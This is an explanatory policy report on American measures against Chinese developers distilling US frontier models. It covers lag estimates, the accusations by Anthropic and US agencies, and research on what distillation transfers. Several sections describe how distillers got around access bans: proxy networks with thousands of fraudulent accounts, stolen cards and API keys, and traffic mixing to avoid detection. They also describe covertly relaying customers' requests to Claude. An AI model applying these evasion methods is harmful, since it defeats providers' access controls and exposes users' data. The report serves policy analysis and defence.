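# Policies to raise the cost of replicating US frontier AI capabilities

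## What are these policies, and how far behind are Chinese developers?

American AI companies and the US government are trying to make it slower and more expensive for Chinese developers to reproduce the capabilities of the best American AI models. The companies refuse to serve customers under Chinese control, forbid customers to train rival models on their models' output, and hide part of that output. A further measure, so far mostly a proposal, would limit the release of American models that anyone can download. The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and Alibaba (Qwen).

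The best Chinese models match what US companies had shown publicly two to eight months earlier, depending on the test. The policies can therefore gain a matter of months, and each has to be worth its drawbacks for a gain of that size.

### How companies sell, release and copy models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models in this report are mostly language models, which take in text and write more of it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their abilities are stored in their parameters, also called weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

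A company can keep those numbers on its own servers and sell access to the model. People call a model closed if it is sold only this way. The customer's software sends requests through a paid interface, called an API, and receives the model's answers. Sellers charge by the token. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for that model as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

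Developers can instead publish a model's parameters, making it open-weight, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is available to download this way. Publication is permanent, and the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove safeguards, share copies, and run them where no developer can monitor or withdraw them.

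Many current models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Moonshot shows this trace to users, while OpenAI does not by default. Google used to show the traces of its Gemini models but later hid them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Google probably did this because it feared copying.

The copying in question is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over unauthorized distillation, which violates the terms set by the teacher's developer.

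The word used to mean something narrower. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8%, and everything else 2% between them. Classical knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trains the student to match that whole distribution. In its simplest form, training minimizes

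Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

where T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. From one example the student learns the right answer, the tempting wrong answer, and how tempting it is.

An API customer gets only the text "Canberra", so the student can learn only to make that word more likely, by minimizing −log S(Canberra). Over an enormous number of samples, this pushes the student in the same direction as the classical method, but each sample carries far less information and the customer pays for every one. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not expose what the classical method needs, and that today's practice is better described as training on synthetic data. An open-weight teacher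 does expose everything the classical method needs.

Distillation is one of several reasons why following costs less than leading. The pioneer pays for failed experiments, while the follower knows from the start that the capability is attainable and can study it by testing the pioneer's product and reading public research. The follower can then buy answers that took the pioneer a great deal of computing and labor to make good. Lambert argues that buying outputs is also one of the few ways a Chinese developer short of chips can get more computing power, and that it lets the developer pay as it goes. The best-known example of following at low cost is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), R1 seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, yet DeepSeek's reported training bill was about $6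 million, far below what the leading American laboratories had spent.

These savings are limited because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The student model must generate its own attempts. According to Interconnects, this takes most of the computing in this stage, and purchased text cannot replace it.

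### The four measures

Customer bans block the most direct route, buying API access. The broad version, a majority-ownership rule, bans customers more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from a barred country, wherever those customers operate. It covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its office in Beijing. Barred users can turn to a proxy service, a reseller that passes on their requests through accounts that hide who they are. AI companies respond with know-your-customer checks, which verify customers' identity and ownership before serving them.

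Terms of use forbid even customers who get access honestly from using the outputs to build a competing model. Lambert recalls American academics worrying about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, and knows of no action against any smaller model builder.

Anti-distillation safeguards target customers who have evaded the ban and ignore the contract. One safeguard is to hide the model's reasoning, so these customers see its conclusions but not the steps behind them. Companies also look for traffic patterns typical of bulk harvesting, and Just Security reports that Anthropic is developing changes to its models that would make their outputs less useful for training a rival.

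Limits on open weights would stop developers from replicating capabilities by downloading a published model. A developer that downloads the weights needs no account and leaves no traffic to inspect. It can also use the classical method or modify the model directly.

### How to measure the lag

Follower lag is the time a Chinese developer takes to match a capability after an American developer first shows it. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. This is reasonable for now because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and have kept up with Chinese closed models. In May 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI, for example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the group's capabilities index, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1.

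One way to measure the lag is to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, a lag of about six months.

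The length of the lag depends on which date ends the count. It was 52 days when Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23, and 64 days when it published the weights on November 4. The figure of 93 days is larger only because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and drops when the next release arrives, so a single reading is little evidence of a trend. The lags at release that Raschka lists do not form a neat line either: 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

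Another method compares the scores of the best US and Chinese models on a single day. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, 31 points above Kimi. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Willison noted that it scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis measure, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. This method needs no historical data, but it gives the gap in points rather than months. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that a gap of about 7 points on its own index corresponded to three months. By May 2026, the average gap was 8 points and the lag was four months.

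Both methods cover only models that companies have released. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka says, and Chinese laboratories may have too.

A more serious problem is that test scores can overstate a model's general ability. A developer can choose which results to publish, train on material that resembles well-known public tests, or let test questions leak into its training data. A match-date calculation then pairs the model with too recent a rival. Lambert thinks Chinese developers have a particular motive to raise their scores in these ways, since high scores win them attention in a crowded market. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected that Kimi K3's scores overstated its ability, though Anthropic competes with Moonshot, the model's developer.

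The best evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek had reported that the model was level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results and kept some of the tests private. It modeled the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting all the results at once gives each model one ability score, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds.

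The two-month figure comes from mixed results on individual tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests. It scored lower than Opus on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults (74% against 79%), on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages (44% against 60%), and on a semi-private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%).

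Tuning may not explain all of that. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows nearly the same pattern as DeepSeek's model, scoring 73% on the public software test and 41% on the private one. Models from all developers bunch together near the top on easier tests and spread out on harder ones. Either way, familiar public tests understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

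### Current estimates

Cybersecurity has had the closest attention because governments want to know how long defenders have before models with dangerous skills can be downloaded. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a shorter gap for one skill, with GLM-5.3 able to build complete software attacks on its own five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. The two findings are compatible because a model can acquire a skill before it is as good at it as the first model was.

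Two government bodies tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was comparable to that of a model from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark, although Z.ai had ranked it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

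| Estimate | Follower | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, match date | 3 months |
| Raschka, Dec 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General index, match date | 6 months |
| Barry, Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index, match date | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
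| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public and private tests | 8 months |

An Epoch AI estimate, repeated by Just Security, put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023. That estimate is now out of date, and it compared countries, so it is not directly comparable with the open-weight averages. It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four. A fair estimate for late 2026 is about three months on broad public indexes and six months or more on hard tests that developers have not seen.

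### What each measure acts on

A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the policies apart:

lag = wait for access + (work left ÷ rate of work)

The wait is the time between an American developer first showing a capability and the follower having usable outputs or weights. The work left is what the follower still has to do when the capability is first shown, and the rate is how much of that work it does per month. By definition, the wait equals the work left divided by the rate, so the equation alone can't predict how long the wait will be.

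As an invented example, suppose matching a capability without help from the American model takes 24 units of work, copying halves that work, and the follower does 4 units a month. With copying and a one-month wait, the lag is 1 + 12/4, or 4 months. Without copying, it is 24/4, or 6 months.

| Change | Term affected | Calculation | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | none | 1 + 12/4 | 4 |
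| Customer ban: finding a proxy service takes a month more | wait | 2 + 12/4 | 5 |
| Terms of use, and the follower obeys them | work left | 0 + 24/4 | 6 |
| Terms of use, and the follower ignores them | none | 1 + 12/4 | 4 |
| Hidden reasoning: outputs save 8 units instead of 12 | work left | 1 + 16/4 | 5 |
| Open-weight limits: the follower loses a download worth 2 units | work left | 1 + 14/4 | 4.5 |

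In this example, six months is the ceiling. A ban and hidden reasoning together already reach it (2 + 16/4 = 6). Tightening either one further adds nothing, because the follower would do better to stop copying and work alone. Measures against copying can therefore add at most the time that copying saves.

The ban's extra month also depends on the follower sitting idle while it looks for a way to get access. If it spends that month on work it would have to do anyway, only 8 of the 12 units remain and the lag is 2 + 8/4 = 4 months, the same as before. Real cases should fall between these two extremes.

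The saving in the open-weight row depends on how good the American model is. A follower that already has a stronger model may save nothing by downloading the American one. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

Export controls on chips, unlike the four measures, aim mainly at the rate of work, which is where the two countries differ most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The rate still matters to the four measures because it determines how long any extra work takes. For example, the 4 extra units of work that hidden reasoning creates take the follower one month at 4 units a month, but two months at 2 units a month.

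## How do Chinese companies train on American models' outputs?

Copying saves a Chinese developer work only if it can collect an American model's outputs in bulk. American companies and the US government say that Chinese developers buy access through resellers, send millions of requests, and use the answers at several stages of training. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's accusations in February, June and September 2026 and from a September advisory by three US agencies. The Chinese government rejects the accusations.

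### Getting access

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get access through proxy services. Each service holds many accounts with Anthropic, which sees only the supposed owner of each account. In September Anthropic reported that these services open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also use API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software) stolen from legitimate companies.

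Banning accounts one at a time does little against such a service. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned ones with new ones. It also mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillers harder to spot. Anthropic says Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts.

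Developers can also reach American models through cloud platforms that resell them, or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models behind a single interface and strip out details about the user. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI describe these routes in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They add that some developers' systems automatically switch to another route when an American company blocks one.

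### What the answers are for

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a company trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the American model's answers. Answers are more useful when they include the reasoning trace, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

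An American model can also score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't reliably judge the quality of a customer-service reply. A strong model can, if the developer gives it a list of criteria. Suppose the student writes four replies and the American model scores them 3, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10, for an average of 5. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training makes the reply that scored 8 more likely, makes those that scored 3 and 4 less likely, and leaves the one that scored 5 about as likely as before. The student trains on its own replies and their scores, not on text written by the American model.

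In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader of this kind. The student model's replies change as it learns, so the developer needs access to the grader throughout training, unless it trains its own grader on the first batch of scores.

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of tasks. A programming task needs existing code, an instruction to change it, and tests that show whether the change works. Writing these by hand is slow, and Anthropic says distillers use American models to produce tens of thousands of them. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. A developer can keep using such tasks to train later models long after losing the accounts it used to create them. Hiding a model's reasoning hinders fine-tuning on traces much more than it hinders grading and task-writing, because a score or a finished task is useful without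 the steps behind it.

With so many uses, it can be hard to say which models count as distilled. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model's output to train a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs many documents through the small model and trains a new language model on the result. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and the answer isn't obvious. Other uses are plainly not distillation. Alibaba's staff used Claude to help with research on model architecture, and SenseTime's used it to monitor training runs, although Anthropic had refused to sell it to either company.

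### What Anthropic has reported

In its February disclosure, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had the smallest share, a little over 150,000. Besides using Claude for grading, it collected written-out reasoning and asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

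MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use. Anthropic caught it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In the lag equation, the wait for access was about a day. A customer ban delays a developer that is still seeking access, but not one that already has thousands of working accounts.

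Anthropic made the next accusation in a letter dated June 10 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to a report carried by The Standard from Reuters, which saw the letter. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The operators wanted Claude's skill at software engineering and multi-step work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

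In September Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover periods from two weeks to three months, so the last column below shows daily averages, taking May to July as 92 days.

| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | – |
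| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
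| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5, at about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time of the letter, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one request per account every 100 seconds.

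The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Some of the other companies' exchanges began as questions from their own customers.

### Passing customers' requests to Claude

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. If those ten days were typical, relayed requests made up about an eighth of Moonshot's traffic to Claude.

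According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same, but it sent Claude Opus only the requests of selected people who were using DeepSeek's models through outside programming tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and ran them through Claude afterwards, without serving Claude's answers to the customers. Most of this began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect sessions from developers abroad.

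Real requests, including long programming sessions that would be hard to invent, make good training material because they show what customers want help with. Chinese developers may be short of such material. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Kevin Xu (2026) calls it a myth that China has a data advantage in building frontier models. Xu had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused in February.

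If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot passed sensitive information from their customers to an American company without giving those customers a say. One user of Moonshot's Kimi, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

Developers can also buy other people's conversations with American models. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, often without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to gather training data. Lawfare has called these logs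 a by-product of the Chinese AI industry that enables distillation. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an Anthropic account, so Anthropic can ban only the reseller.

### What the US government says

The White House made its first broad accusation on April 23, 2026. Michael Kratsios, head of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory, AA26-251A, followed on September 8 and names six companies and the American models each one used.

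| Company (and its models) | Period | American models used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 to GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, K3) | since at least mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 to Fable 5, Gemini 2.5, several GPT models up to GPT-5 Pro, Grok Code Fast-1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | late 2025 | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | late 2025 | Claude Code and Claude models, Gemini 1 to 3 Pro |
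| StepFun (Step 4) | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies' advisory names six developers, including StepFun, which is not among the seven in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's list includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the advisory does not name. The advisory is broader because it covers OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

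NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic on two points. They call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale of the companies' effort doesn't show how much they gained, which researchers dispute. The agencies also say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, being aware of a campaign is different from directing it, and the agencies say only that awareness is likely.

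Some of the dates in these accounts conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek used the models on its list to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The list therefore can't describe how DeepSeek made the original R1, though the agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. The dates in Anthropic's report raise a similar question. At least one Qwen 3.6 model was already out in May, so Alibaba either began collecting Claude's reasoning before the months that Anthropic counted or used it only in later versions. Separately, Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without an account.

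### How the accusers identified the companies

To accuse a company, an investigator has to show that many accounts belong together, that the company is behind them, and that it wants the answers for training. Anthropic explained in February how it had done this. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). The metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the requests, because ordinary customers don't send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt through hundreds of accounts.

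By September, Anthropic could describe how some companies' training systems worked internally. It may have learned part of this from the companies' own use of Claude. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software, which allowed Anthropic to see the software.

Because the logs are private, outsiders can compare the dates with public model releases, but they can't recount the exchanges or confirm who sent them. The counts for each company probably involve some judgment, since developers share proxy services, and some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

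Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that the February disclosure came as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for stricter controls. Anthropic argued in the disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

Other American companies have made similar reports. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google has also published information about attacks on its services, but Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, described Anthropic's February report as the most detailed of the three. The government's advisory supports these reports, but it may rest partly on Anthropic's logs, because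 Anthropic has been sharing technical evidence with the authorities since February. Chinese developers have very likely collected American outputs on a large scale, since three competing companies and three agencies have reported the same behavior. The number of exchanges and the claims about particular companies depend much more on Anthropic's word.

### China's reply

The Chinese government responded to the advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded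 to requests for comment on the advisory.

The Commerce Ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of treating a normal commercial matter as aggression in order to suppress competition. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that some American companies have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, had made a similar case in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), calling Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

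Anthropic and the US agencies both call distillation legitimate. They object to stolen cards, false identities and the use of outputs without permission, and the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, does not address any of these. The charge of a double standard is weaker than it sounds because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, as the ministry itself pointed out, so an American company can distill one without deceiving anybody. The ministry's objection that the accusations have no legal basis is harder to dismiss, because a company can break a supplier's terms without breaking the law. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies.

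## How much does training on American outputs speed up Chinese developers?

Measures against distillation can delay Chinese developers by at most the time that distillation saves them. Nobody has published a direct measurement of that time, and well-informed people disagree about whether it is large.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it gives them significantly shorter development times and lower training costs.

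In its own experiments, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic found that distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Distillation could also help a model toward dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic argues that general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a student model that learns it improves well beyond the topics it copied. If so, refusing to answer sensitive questions won't keep the related skills from spreading. But Anthropic doesn't give scores or the size of the student model, which matters because a weak student has much more to gain than one already near the frontier.

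Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities, and that its effect would be hard to express in months. He said the gains are uneven. A developer with no training data for a skill can improve quickly by copying it from another model, but developers use much of the traffic only to clean up existing data, which many models can do. Training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and researchers can't easily predict when. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires attempts generated by the student model itself.

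He was discussing a total of about 16 million exchanges and dismissed DeepSeek's share, about 150,000, as negligible. In September, however, Anthropic attributed 80 times as many exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek. His argument that the volume was too small to matter no longer holds, but his points about reinforcement learning and the difficulty of using the data still do.

### What students learn from a teacher

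Researchers can isolate a teacher model's contribution by training the same student model on different versions of the same material. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) did this with three small open-weight students and two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Each student trained separately on full reasoning traces and on final answers alone. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved.

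| Student | GSM8K, full reasoning | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full reasoning | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

On the easier problems, the reasoning helped every student model far more than the answers did. On the harder ones, the benefit varied by student. The smallest Llama model gained less than 2 points from the reasoning, while the Qwen model, half the size of the larger Llama, gained 34. A student's prior training seems to matter as much as the teacher's outputs.

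Student models can learn from incomplete reasoning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on the summaries of reasoning that commercial frontier models provide, and the students gained some real ability. A developer can also get more out of the same text by giving more weight to the most useful examples. When the teacher's outputs had been altered to hinder copying, this weighting raised students' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by roughly half, compared with training on every example equally.

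The leading Chinese models mastered school math long ago, so their gains will be smaller than those of the small models in the table. Their developers may also get better results by rewriting a teacher model's reasoning than by copying it word for word. *TraceForge* (2026) changed only the reasoning between the questions and answers. Training on reasoning in the style of the student's own model family beat training on the teacher's original by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another.

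Test scores can exaggerate how much a model has learned from distillation. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation raised a model's score on 1,273 medical exam questions from 72.9% to 76.3%. When the researchers used the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, distillation raised the score from 74.7% to 84.4%. Yet a step-by-step audit found more errors in the model's reasoning after distillation than before. The audit relied mostly on AI judges, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Distillation of this kind could be one reason Chinese models do better on familiar public tests than on CAISI's private ones.

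Extra data stops helping at some point. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained a student model with 1.7 billion parameters on records from a teacher, a procedure that called a model many times in a branching tree. The student stopped improving after two passes through the data, and more records, longer training and a different mix of data all failed to bring it up to the teacher's level. The teacher nearly always improved when it was allowed more calls, up to 85 per problem, but the student showed no clear trend.

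Import AI (2025) summarized a larger study that used up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation worked better than ordinary training when data was fairly scarce, but worse when the student model had enough data or computing power. It could also work poorly when the teacher model was far more capable than the student. The study covered initial training on general text, whereas Chinese developers use American outputs mostly at later stages of training.

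A model sometimes gains no more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from training on its own. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes how the startup CTGT trained an American model on financial reasoning. A version trained on its own outputs scored as high as one trained on the outputs of a more advanced Chinese model. The experiment covers a single narrow subject, and CTGT has a commercial interest in cheap specialized models. Still, few distillation experiments make this comparison, and without it researchers can credit the stronger model with gains that the weaker one could have made by training on its own outputs.

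### How much text the campaigns collected

In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported the number of exchanges rather than the amount of text available for training. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all the exchanges, would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. He therefore accepted that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model.

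The table repeats this calculation with the reported counts and extends it to Alibaba. It uses Anthropic's current rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The low price is for the smaller number of tokens if all are input, and the high price is for the larger number if all are output.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's set | List price |
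|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16.4 million | 164–410 billion | 8–21 | $0.7–8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–189 | $6–76 million |

These totals probably count much of the text several times, because each request an agent makes during a task normally includes the whole session so far. In a session of 20 exchanges that each add 1,000 new tokens, the first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 20,000. Together they contain 210,000, an average of 10,500 each, which is close to Lambert's lower figure. But the finished transcript is only 20,000 tokens long. If all of Alibaba's exchanges followed this pattern, it collected about 151 billion tokens of distinct text, or between seven and eight times the size of Olmo 3's set.

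Even that may be more than it needed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer can distill DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Training a model to do many kinds of long software tasks surely takes more. Still, a company with this much text could lose most of its accounts and have plenty left to train on, so blocking half the traffic may reduce the benefit by much less than half.

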